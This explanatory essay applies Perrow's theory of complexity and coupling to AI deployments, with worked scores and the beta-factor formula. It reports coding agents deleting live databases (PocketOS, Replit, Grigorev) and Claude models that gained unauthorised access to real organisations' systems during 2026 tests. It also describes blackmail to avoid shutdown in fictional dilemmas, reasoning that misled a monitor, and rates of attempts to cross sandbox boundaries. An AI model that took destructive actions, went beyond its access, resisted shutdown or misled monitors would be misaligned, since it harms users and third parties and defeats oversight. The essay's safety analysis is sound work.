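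As for coupling, a letter in deployment A can wait until tomorrow, and the clerk can write it without the model. Deployment B gets one mark because its protections against a bad change (the isolated copy, the tests and the review) all had to be set up beforehand. In deployment C, a command takes effect at once, the one live database has no spare in service, and the staff cannot replace lost records. The shop in deployment D has plenty of spare stock, but it has only one route from order to dispatch, and its two employees could not do the work of the copies.

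The scores and the equal weighting of the marks are illustrative. Perrow gave no weights, and an engineer might reasonably think that instant, irreversible deletion should count for more than anything else in C's column. With six marks on each axis, changing one judgement moves a deployment by a sixth of the scale. For example, the staff might be able to rebuild part of C's customer database from payment records and old emails. If C lost its mark for few substitutes as a result, its coupling would fall from 0.67 to 0.5, halfway between loose and tight.

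The difference between B and C, which use the same agent, is more robust. They are two marks apart on complexity and three on coupling, so several judgements would have to change for them to have the same position.

### The range and three ways to summarise it

A model's range can be defined as the set of positions of all its deployments. For a model M,

R(M) = {(I(S), C(S)) : S is a deployment of M}

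If the four deployments were the only ones, the range would be {(0.17, 0), (0.33, 0.17), (0.67, 0.67), (0.83, 0.83)}. These points run from near the linear, loosely coupled corner to near the complex, tightly coupled one. Anyone who wants a single position for the model has to choose one of these points or calculate a new one, and the right choice depends on what they want to know.

The model doesn't force every system that uses it towards the dangerous corner, at least on the coupling axis. Deployment A, the clerk's office, is the lowest point, at (0.17, 0), and has no marks of tight coupling. Nuclear fuel, by contrast, does something like forcing power plants towards that corner.

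An insurer or regulator may care more about the worst point, which shows how far towards the dangerous corner people have taken the model. Here that is deployment D, which scores highest on both axes. There isn't always a single worst point. If the shop kept enough staff to process orders by hand, D would lose two marks of coupling and move to (0.83, 0.5). It would then be more complex than C but less tightly coupled, so neither would be plainly worse, and the answer would have to include both.

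The average weighted by use describes a typical task. Suppose that out of every 1,000 tasks the model performs, 900 are in A, 80 in B, 15 in C and 5 in D. The average complexity is

0.9 × 1/6 + 0.08 × 2/6 + 0.015 × 4/6 + 0.005 × 5/6 ≈ 0.19

and the same calculation for coupling gives about 0.03. The average position, (0.19, 0.03), is almost that of the letter-writing office. If the company in C stopped using its agent and those 15 tasks became letters, the average would move only to (0.18, 0.02). An average dominated by A therefore reveals almost nothing about whether C exists, although C is where a mistake could wipe out a business.

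Data on real use also places one company's models at many points on a chart, though the axes are not Perrow's. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. The company had its Claude model rate each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then grouped similar calls and plotted each group's average. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8 and 2.9.

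Most of the actions looked safe. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. But 0.8 per cent of that sample is about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic warns that such averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier". Anthropic also sampled individual calls, so a coding job with hundreds of small edits counts for far more in the averages than a deployment that does its work in two or three steps. Counting each deployment once would give a different result.

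Anthropic often cannot see what its customers have built around the model. An agent that appears to act alone may have a person checking its output later. A model's developer therefore cannot fully work out the model's range, because many of the marks concern things only its customers know.

### A deleted database

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had an accident of the kind that threatens deployment C on 24 April 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version where mistakes should do no harm. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway, but that volume held the live database.

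The agent had found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. In nine seconds, one command deleted the database and, as far as PocketOS could tell, the backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people who had arrived to collect a car.

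Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but there was no such delay when a program sent the request directly to Railway's servers. The deletion also spread to the backups, which made them look unavailable. Railway had separate copies elsewhere in case of disasters, and it restored the data.

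These facts fit much of Perrow's description of a system accident. The login problem, the stray token, its overly broad access, the missing delay and the link between database and backups were each survivable alone. The facts fit less well on comprehension, since the people at PocketOS could work out what had happened fairly soon afterwards. They had no time to intervene, so tight coupling probably contributed more to the damage than complexity did.

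PocketOS also thought it was running something closer to deployment B. Its founder, Jer Crane, said the company had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the task was confined to the test version. The agent could still reach the live database. The accident suggests scoring a deployment by everything the agent can reach, including by unintended routes, because its instructions describe only what people hope it will do.

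An earlier case supports the same conclusion. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent evidently could still make them.

The recovery at PocketOS also shows why the scores for deployment C can be disputed. Before Railway found the data, Crane was rebuilding what he could from payment records, calendars and emails. These substitutes were unplanned and incomplete, so a 0 and a 1 for "few substitutes" would both be partly right. How to classify Railway's disaster copies again depends on the unit. Railway had built them in as a backup, but Crane was apparently not counting on them, so for PocketOS they were closer to a lucky find, which Perrow would have taken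 as a sign of loose coupling.

### Moving a deployment on the chart

After the accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs (Tom's Hardware, 2026) and delayed the deletion of backups too. Every agent with access to a Railway database became less tightly coupled to it that week, although nobody had retrained a model and customers did not have to change anything.

A delay of this kind reduces coupling. For deployment C, it removes the mark for a process that cannot wait, which lowers coupling from 0.67 to 0.5. Other ways of making actions reversible, such as keeping old versions of a file, work similarly. All of these help only if someone notices the mistake before the time runs out. PocketOS would have noticed within minutes, because its customers were standing at rental counters, but if an agent altered one price in a thousand, the error might go unnoticed for more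 than 48 hours.

Permissions mostly affect complexity. Railway's tokens can cover a whole account, a workspace, a single project or one of its environments. If the company in C switches from an account-wide token to one for the project at hand, the token no longer gives access to unrelated data, and C loses a mark of complexity. Together with the delay, this moves C from (0.67, 0.67) to (0.5, 0.5). Limiting the token to the test environment would go further and turn C into something like B. Narrow permissions are more work, because people have to choose and manage more of them. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's customers could not easily tell which token to pick, and that the easiest path gave them more access than they needed.

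An approval step loosens coupling by making the process wait for a person. Whether it also prevents accidents depends on whether that person understands what they are approving. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was at his computer, following what his agent did, when it destroyed the database of his online courses in February 2026. He describes how a series of reasonable steps led to the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata.

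Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a "state file" that lists what it has created. Grigorev had put a new website into the same setup as his course platform to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them apart. He had just changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform started building everything again. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied his old files across. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. It then proposed to remove the duplicates by having Terraform destroy everything listed in the state file.

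The command looked logical to Grigorev, and he let it run. It deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, his cloud provider, found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake reached the course platform only because the two projects shared a setup. Grigorev could have stopped the command and had time to think about it, but he didn't know that the list had changed. His lack of information was a problem of complexity, which an approval button would not have solved.

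Users can also stop requiring approval as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns this off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. A deployment can therefore become more tightly coupled while its design on paper stays the same. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* discusses a similar process in organisations called "practical drift", in which what people do slowly departs from the written procedure.

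Anthropic interprets its figures more favourably. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which suggests that they have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This is a reasonable way to supervise deployment B, where a bad change sits in an isolated copy until someone reviews it, but in deployment C a person may have only nine seconds to interrupt.

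Fallbacks loosen coupling by giving people another way to reach the goal. In deployment D, the fallback would be staff who can process orders by hand, and they would need practice. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, people lose both attention and skill as a system becomes more automated, so an operator who suddenly has to take over may not know enough to do so. If a shop has not handled an order manually for two years, its staff may no longer be able to, even if its records still list manual processing as a fallback.

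Links to other software can affect both complexity and coupling. Each automatic trigger in D fixes the order of two steps and removes the pause between them. It also creates a route by which one copy's mistake can return to that copy. If the shop held refunds until an employee released them each evening, a faulty refund could no longer set off a chain of orders within seconds, but customers would wait longer for their money.

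### Safeguards that add complexity

Perrow distrusted safety devices because they are also components. On page 73 of *Normal Accidents*, he cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that engineers mainly defended against common-mode failures by adding backup components, and that these additions were also the main source of such failures. Ohio University recounts Perrow's example of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where a safety committee insisted on adding a piece of zirconium sheet metal that wasn't on the blueprints. The metal came loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

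Software safeguards can cause the same kind of trouble. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions was a good safeguard on the website, but it didn't cover the other route, so the same action had two different outcomes. Anyone who had learned from the website that deletions were reversible would have been wrong about the other route. Extending the delay to that route loosened the coupling and reduced the complexity.

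After his accident, Grigorev added a safeguard that loosens coupling but adds some complexity. Every night, an automatic process now creates a database from the latest backup, checks that it works, switches it off, and deletes the previous day's copy. This confirms that the backups are usable, which he had never fully tested, and gives him a substitute that is almost ready to run. But it also means that a program deletes a near-copy of the live database every day, and if someone mixed up the names, it could delete the live database instead. Grigorev judged the tradeoff worthwhile, and he is probably right, since untested backups had already failed him once.

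His other changes carry less of this risk. For example, he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, which adds no new program that could go wrong. As a rough guide, a safeguard that removes a permission or an automatic link tends to make a deployment more linear, while one that adds a component tends to make it more complex, especially if the new component shares a password, a storage account or a delete command with the thing it protects. At PocketOS, the same command deleted both the database and its ordinary backups.

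Extra information can make a failure harder to understand. During the Three Mile Island accident, two pressure gauges contradicted each other and left the operators more confused. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* applies this to tools that explain an AI system's faults, arguing that an explanation that is sometimes wrong may delay a repair more than a plain signal that something has broken.

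### Rating each thing the AI controls

The closest published equivalent to the scoring of deployments A to D is also in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, by Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. They rate individual "targets", which are smaller than a deployment. An analyst lists the targets that an AI component can affect, such as a valve, a flow of liquid or a conversation, and rates coupling and interaction separately for each. A grid then converts the two ratings into a risk of system accidents.

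| | Linear | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High coupling | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium coupling | Low | Medium | High |
| Low coupling | Low | Low | Medium |

Williams and Yampolskiy rate two functions of HAL 9000, the fictional computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They rate its control of life support as high risk, because pressures in different chambers can suddenly affect each other, and its control of navigation as low risk, because the crew plans manoeuvres long in advance. Both functions have moderately complex interactions, so the difference comes entirely from coupling. They also give a robot vacuum cleaner two ratings, medium for its movements around the house and low for the cleanliness of the floor.

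If each target in deployment C is rated separately on the grid, the code might get a low risk and the database a high one. Most of the agent's actions are code edits, which are about as harmless as in B if the company keeps old versions. The danger comes from the agent's access to the database. A single point for C that averages all the agent's actions can hide this danger, much as averaging all of a model's uses can hide the danger of C. Williams and Yampolskiy also advise repeating the analysis with the line between the AI and its surroundings drawn in different places, so that the result does not depend on one choice of unit.

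The paper's scheme also rates four things that affect whether people can step in: how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how well people can see what is happening, how often anyone looks, and how easily they can correct a fault. For deployment C, these ratings are more informative than the six marks of coupling. A delay of seconds combined with occasional attention describes the weakness at PocketOS almost exactly. The paper recommends oversight or monitoring in such cases, but monitoring alone would have recorded a nine-second deletion without stopping it. The paper's separate advice to put conventional safeguards and human oversight on anything that could cause great damage would have been more useful.

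The grid reduces two axes to one grade, so a linear system with high coupling gets the same "medium" as a complex system with low coupling. A dam and a university would share a grade, although they fail in different ways and need different remedies. The scheme also estimates likely damage partly from how much energy a system contains, and it puts computers in the lowest class. Energy is a useful measure for explosions, but it can understate the harm from losing a company's records.

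For medium or higher risk, the paper recommends reducing complexity around the AI and adding centralised control. By its own summary of Perrow, however, centralisation lowers complexity but tightens coupling. C and D are already tightly coupled, so centralising control could undo some of the benefit of reducing their complexity.

Estimates of the worst case can also be wrong. The scheme asks analysts to imagine a hostile person in control of the AI and estimate the most harm that person could do. For the vacuum cleaner, Williams and Yampolskiy estimated a few hundred dollars of damage. They later added a footnote about a woman who was sleeping on her floor when a similar robot got tangled in her hair, and paramedics had to free her. The robot was doing its normal job, but they had not accounted for people who sleep on the floor.

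## What the model brings to every deployment

The four deployments in the worked example shared one mark of complexity, limited understanding, which came from the model. If a model had enough marks like this in every deployment, an organisation's decisions about permissions and approvals would matter less, and a single position on Perrow's chart would describe the model fairly well.

### The case for a single point

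Bianchi and colleagues drew AI this way. Their version of the chart repeats four of Perrow's entries (nuclear plants, universities, manufacturing and rail transport) and adds two points, labelled "Current AI" and "Future AI Models". In 2023 they did not yet consider AI tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another, but they expected more of these connections to move it into the same corner as nuclear plants.

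Their best example of complexity is machine translation. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, such as labelling the parts of speech, replacing the words and adding the right endings. Engineers checked the result of each step, so they could catch an error before it reached the next one. A modern program does the whole job in one neural network, without these checkpoints. This also affects coupling, because an error that engineers could once have caught between steps now passes straight through to the output.

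Bianchi and colleagues also add two dimensions to Perrow's. One is availability. Few organisations can build a reactor, but almost anyone can get a model, so failures can start in many places and many of the people running the technology will have little experience. The other is incompleteness. People expect a power plant to work under normal conditions, whereas an AI system works only up to some level of accuracy and may do badly on data unlike its training data.

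A defender of the single point could add that Perrow's own entries were just as rough. He gave aircraft one position, although airlines and air forces use them very differently. A single point for AI could be useful in the same way if most deployments were moving towards it. Some clearly have. The blog post *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* says AI was loosely coupled until OpenAI began supporting plug-ins, which connect its chatbot to other services. Companies have since let coding agents change live databases.

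### What a confirmation screen changes

The single point is a problem because Bianchi and colleagues derive coupling from connections. One of their cases is a self-driving car with a language model that talks to the driver. They call it tightly coupled because the language model would have to interact with the brakes, the steering and the accelerator. They suggest loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the driver to confirm each operation.

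The position on the chart belongs to the car, because it depends on the screen, which is not part of the language model. If a carmaker put the screen in one car and left it out of another, the two cars would have different positions even though they used the same model.

Their essay also describes a voice assistant that let children order toys without their parents noticing. They say this shows how tightly such assistants are coupled to services like credit cards, but elsewhere they say that current AI models are not tightly coupled. Both statements can be true if coupling depends on what people connect to a model, but they are hard to reconcile with placing "Current AI" at one point on the chart.

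The added dimensions don't support a single position for the model either. Availability affects the number of deployments, and so the number of chances for an accident, but not where any deployment falls on the chart. On incompleteness, Bianchi and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked only 80 per cent of the time, and reply that it may depend on what happens the rest of the time. For an AI model, what happens then depends mostly on the deployment.

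Their essay assumed that AI systems were "highly specialized for individual tasks". One point on Perrow's chart is a reasonable simplification for a specialised system, such as a translation program, because its uses resemble each other. General-purpose models have made that simplification much worse since the essay was written.

### Whether AI pushes every system the same way

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, attributes both of Perrow's properties to AI more firmly. He argues that many algorithms are black boxes whose behaviour nobody can formally prove or fully test in advance, and that they act so fast that people may not be able to stop an error even if they notice it. He concludes that many AI applications may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power.

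Maas makes an exception, though, for applications where slow-moving human organisations act on the results. A court's use of a biased sentencing algorithm is a serious problem, but some of these decisions can wait, so people have a chance to find the mistakes. These people are an ordinary part of how the system works, not an added safety measure. In high-frequency trading or on a battlefield, by contrast, competition rewards speed and removes the delay. Maas calls for research into which applications are most prone to normal accidents. Such research would be unnecessary if they all had the same position on Perrow's chart.

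Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, made a different claim in a 2021 workshop paper. As Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA* summarises it, some innate features of AI tend to make whatever it touches more complex and more tightly coupled. This is a claim about movement on the chart. If P(O) is an organisation's position before it adopts model M, and P(O + M) is its position afterwards, then the shift is

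Δ(O, M) = P(O + M) − P(O)

Giving the model a single position implies that P(O + M) is roughly the same for every organisation. On Chan's view, organisations can end up in very different places, as long as the shift is usually towards the dangerous corner. He also holds that the risk is greatest when the organisation was already complex and tightly coupled, so he evidently thinks the starting point matters.

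Chan's claim is more plausible for complexity than for coupling. Suppose only one clerk in an insurance office can write its letters. If a model can draft them, a colleague can fill in when the clerk is ill. On the scale from the worked example, the office gains the mark for limited understanding and loses the mark for few substitutes, so the shift is (+0.17, −0.17). Reason accepts that chatbots could loosen some systems by providing alternative links. A "tendency" can hold despite a few exceptions like this, but someone would have to count them, and neither Chan's argument, as Reason reports it, nor Maas's paper includes a count.

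Reason also quotes John Sviokla, who has a doctorate in management information systems, as saying that a closed algorithm is "de facto tightly coupled" because people who cannot look inside it can only use it or reject it. By Perrow's definitions, however, being unable to look inside an algorithm is a sign of complexity, and being free to reject it is a sign of loose coupling. Coupling becomes tight once the organisation no longer has any other way of doing the work.

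### Four traits that travel with a model

Since connections come from the deployment, whatever a model contributes to every deployment is most likely to be on the complexity axis. Four traits of a model seem to be present in every deployment.

Every deployment shares the trait of limited understanding because the model's inner workings are opaque. Maas adds that people may not know what a near-accident would look like in such a system and so cannot learn from one. Opacity does more harm in some deployments than in others. A clerk can judge whether a letter is correct without knowing how the model wrote it, but an engineer who wants to know what an agent will do during a night of unsupervised work has no finished work to check yet.

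A general-purpose model also does many jobs with one network, which resembles the heat exchanger in Perrow's account of common-mode connections. One fault in the network can affect several abilities, whereas in the old translation programs a fault in the step that added word endings left the dictionary intact. This can create a common-mode connection within a deployment only if the deployment uses the model for several jobs, as when an online shop has copies of it handling orders, stock and refunds. An office that uses the model only for letters doesn't meet this condition.

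People often have to check a model's output indirectly, which is another of Perrow's marks. How indirect the check is depends heavily on the deployment and the people in it. Bianchi and colleagues mention a translation system that turned "Good morning" into "Attack them" and got an innocent man into trouble. Someone who read both languages could have seen the error at once. Anyone who relied on the translation could check only whether it made sense, and a coherent mistranslation like this one would pass that check.

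Errors on unfamiliar inputs have no exact equivalent among Perrow's six marks, which may be why Bianchi and colleagues made incompleteness a separate dimension. The weakness is in the model, but the deployment determines how often it matters. A model that answers the public will receive unfamiliar inputs every day, while one that sorts a single company's standard forms may hardly ever receive any.

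Opacity is the only property that adds a mark to every deployment. In the worked example, it adds one-sixth of the complexity scale and nothing to coupling. This sets a minimum level of complexity for the model, but its deployments can still fall across most of the chart. The minimum could change, since researchers are trying to make models easier to understand.

### What a single component hides

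The calculation for opacity treats the model as one part with one mark. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, objects that a large model collapses "a vast array of components, inputs, and human discretion" into one. Kroll and colleagues accept that such a model can look like a simplification, since one component seems to leave fewer interactions to worry about.

One of their examples is a hospital algorithm that chose patients for extra care. Its developers measured how ill each patient was by the cost of their past treatment. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed. The developers were worried about bias and still missed this. A hospital using the algorithm would have seen each patient's score, but not the choice of measure behind it.

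Anthropic's account of its model Claude Mythos 5 contains a more recent case of buried discretion. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. One practised on tasks that engineers had made impossible and was rewarded only for accepting failure instead of getting round the obstacle. The other skipped these exercises and did slightly worse on tests of its conduct, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released the second version. The company now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the unusually bad behaviour of the model customers received.

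One way to put these hidden interactions on the chart is to place the network itself, as Perrow placed aircraft. Its calculations run in a fixed order without a pause, and nobody can follow how the results combine, so it would probably count as both complex and tightly coupled. That position would be the same in every deployment, because the parameters are the same. This may be the best version of the single-position view, but as with aircraft and airways, it doesn't settle the position of the surrounding system. A tightly coupled network can be part of a loosely coupled system, for example if the letters it writes can wait a few days.

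Kroll and colleagues prefer a wider definition of an AI system, one that includes data collection, training, the choice of measures, purchasing, and the incentives of the people involved. They argue that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact and is hard to describe in terms of the parts alone. A model's scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) are therefore useful facts about a component, but they cannot establish that the system is safe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes the same position, drawing on Leveson's principle that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

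The wider boundary includes the decision about Mythos 5, but it makes deployments harder to place on Perrow's chart. Every deployment of the model would include the same training process at Anthropic, along with everything specific to the customer. An analyst would still need to know which of the model's behaviors carry over from one customer to another.

### How far trained behaviour carries over

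A model's parameters stay the same between deployments, but its behaviour may not. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests built on fictional dilemmas, in which a model could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models from the Claude 4 family sometimes did so. The researchers mostly blame gaps in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations, while in the tests the model had to act on its own with software tools. The training had been good enough for models that people mainly talked to, but it failed when the same kind of model was used as an agent.

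The researchers first trained a model on dilemmas similar to the test. With about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well, misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

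Other training carried over much better. One dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. These conversations looked very different from the test because the model took no actions in them. Training on them reduced misbehaviour about as much as the best training on test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Training on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably also helped.

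A model can therefore have fairly general habits, which the single-position view requires. But developers cannot assume that a habit they have seen in one setting is general. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. Knowing how a model was fine-tuned is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave in other settings.

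Small features of a deployment can also change a model's behaviour. In one test by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Many companies give their assistants their own names, though the effect might be much weaker in ordinary products than in a dramatic story. A list of the deployment's tools and permissions would not include the name.

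### The test incidents of 2026

In several accidents during safety testing, a fault in the deployment combined with a fault in the model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to find hidden information on a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems the model could attack.

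These were faults in the deployment, and Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it changed its assessment, and it now says the models also showed biased reasoning, because they tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, because they kept working on the task when this could do harm. TechSpot quotes the company as admitting both a "failure of operational security" and that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

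Mythos 5 provides the clearest evidence of bias. Anthropic took the results the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of it. The copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified only about 1 per cent as real. The model was able to recognise the evidence, but the long run of earlier steps apparently kept it from doing so.

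Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. When Anthropic added signs that the systems were real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the connection was live stopped the model from going ahead with that plan.

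Claude Opus 4.7, involved in another of the incidents, had a different weakness. Its reasoning described the target as a real company but treated attacking it as part of the exercise. In replays, proof that the company was long established made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. One sentence in the instructions would probably have prevented this incident, even with the connection open and the model unchanged.

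The other two models had no way to end their tasks. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed, again because of a misconfiguration. It tried seven more times before the session ended. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut down the target machine at its 24-hour limit. When Anthropic replayed that moment and told the model it could stop without a penalty, it always stopped within four turns.

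Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. That is a strong argument for blaming the deployment, but the same reasoning also applies to the model, since one that took the evidence seriously could have had an open connection and left other people's systems alone. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions there too, so this kind of behaviour required a connection of some kind, but not a misconfigured one.

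The instructions described the connection the testers intended, much as the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only that someone had sent the signal to close the valve. Mythos 5's bias then made the false statement harder to correct. Neither fault alone accounts for what happened. They combined in an unplanned interaction of the kind Perrow's complexity axis describes.

The model's reasoning could also mislead its supervisors. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring programs on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation. When Anthropic gave it the actions and their results without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A customer who reads an agent's explanations to find out what it is doing is relying on an indirect gauge, and with this model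 that gauge could be badly wrong.

### Different models in the same situation

Anthropic simulated these situations and tested eight of its models in them. In the hacking exercise, a model could succeed only by going outside the permitted limits. The other test used ordinary programming and data work that a model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its isolated environment.

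| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Results in the hacking exercise ranged from 12 to 82 per cent across models, although every model had the same kind of instructions, tools and targets. Most of the difference presumably came from the models, which suggests that the deployment is not all that matters.

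However, the models rank differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6 in the hacking exercise but far better in ordinary work. This would not happen if each model were equally reckless in everything it did. Anthropic's summary says that Mythos 5 was the most likely to try to leave its isolated environment, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

These rates probably overstate the danger in normal use. Another AI program ran the tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. Anthropic has doubts about using the results to rank its models precisely.

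The percentages measure how often a component does something harmful, as an engineer might record how often a type of valve sticks. They do not measure complexity or coupling. Replacing a bad valve with a good one makes a plant safer without necessarily moving it on Perrow's chart. A model's habits affect its deployment's position only if they change how the parts interact or how well people can follow those interactions, as Mythos 5's misleading explanations did.

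Anthropic also compared the models by replaying three of the real incidents up to just before a harmful step and letting nine models choose what to do next. The test is artificial because each model gets only one turn and inherits a history of actions that another model may have taken. At the decisive moment in the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of replays and the newer Opus 5 in all of them. In the research model's incident, Mythos 5 held back in about 38 per cent and Opus 5 in almost none. A company that replaced Mythos 5 with Opus 5 because of the first result would have made the second situation worse.

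## What happens when many deployments share one model

Suppose 200 insurance offices use the same model to draft letters, and each has a clerk who reads every letter before it goes out. Each office is near the linear, loosely coupled corner of Perrow's chart. If the model stops working for one office, the letters can wait a day, and after that the office can hire a temporary typist from an agency. If the model stops working for all 200 offices on the same morning and stays down for a week, they will all call the same agency, which may have 20 typists.

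An office scores 0 for "few substitutes" on the assumption that it fails alone. The 200 offices together need a separate score because they share some of the slack that each relies on. As with aircraft and airways, the positions of the parts do not determine the position of the whole system. How tightly coupled the system is depends on what connects the deployments.

### Similar errors, shared dependence and direct interaction

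| Link | How several deployments go wrong | Coupling or correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar errors | The same kind of input misleads every copy | Correlation |
| Shared dependence | An outage, update or withdrawal reaches every deployment | Coupling, through the provider |
| Direct interaction | One copy acts on another's output | Coupling, between deployments |

Suppose a model misreads a certain drug abbreviation. It may do so in a hospital in Leeds and in another in Lyon, possibly months apart, since each mistake happens only when a doctor uses that abbreviation. Neither mistake causes the other, so this is not coupling in Perrow's sense.

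Shared dependence is coupling, because trouble at the provider reaches the hospitals. It also adds complexity, because it is a common-mode connection. An organisation that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers avoids most of this dependence, although its copy still makes errors similar to those of other copies. An outage at the developer can't stop that copy, and the organisation decides when to install updates.

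Direct interaction resembles the triggers between copies inside deployment D's online shop, except that the copies belong to different organisations. If a shop's purchasing agent bargains with a supplier's sales agent, neither company can see the whole exchange from the inside. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call behaviour emergent if it arises from the interaction of components and nobody can deduce it from the components alone. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, trading agents on an electricity grid copy each other's moves and make prices swing.

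The grid scenario also suggests how correlation can turn into coupling. If copies of one model all overestimate tomorrow's demand for electricity, their errors are only correlated. But if they all buy electricity, and each purchase raises the price that the others use to decide what to do next, one copy's error starts to affect the rest.

Similar errors can also leave a system without a working substitute. A hospital might have one copy of a model check letters written by another and count the checker as a backup. If both copies misread the same abbreviation, the checker will miss the error, and the hospital will have less protection than its staff expect.

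### The beta-factor formula

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much a common cause matters. It divides each component's failures into a share β that hits all the components together and a remainder that hits them one at a time. If three deployments each fail with probability p, then

P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

The first term is the chance of a common failure, and the second is the chance that three separate failures happen to coincide. If p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is

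0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ = 0.001 + 0.000000729 ≈ 0.001

If the failures were independent, the chance would be 0.01³ = 0.000001, or about a thousandth as much. Almost all of the result comes from the first term, which does not shrink as the number of deployments grows. With seven more deployments as backups, the chance that all ten fail would still be about 0.001.

In this model, a common cause makes failures more likely to happen together but doesn't add to them. The expected number of failures among the three deployments is 0.03 with or without it, and the chance that at least one fails drops slightly, from about 0.030 to 0.028. Simultaneous failures hardly matter for three insurance offices, but they are much worse than separate ones for three hospitals that send patients to each other in an emergency.

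The formula assumes that every deployment has the same p, that p is small, that a common cause hits either all the deployments or none, and that the other failures are independent. It also requires a known value of β. The all-or-none assumption fits an outage fairly well but fits similar errors badly, because a confusing abbreviation affects only the deployments that receive it. For such errors, "all three fail" has to mean that they fail on the same input.

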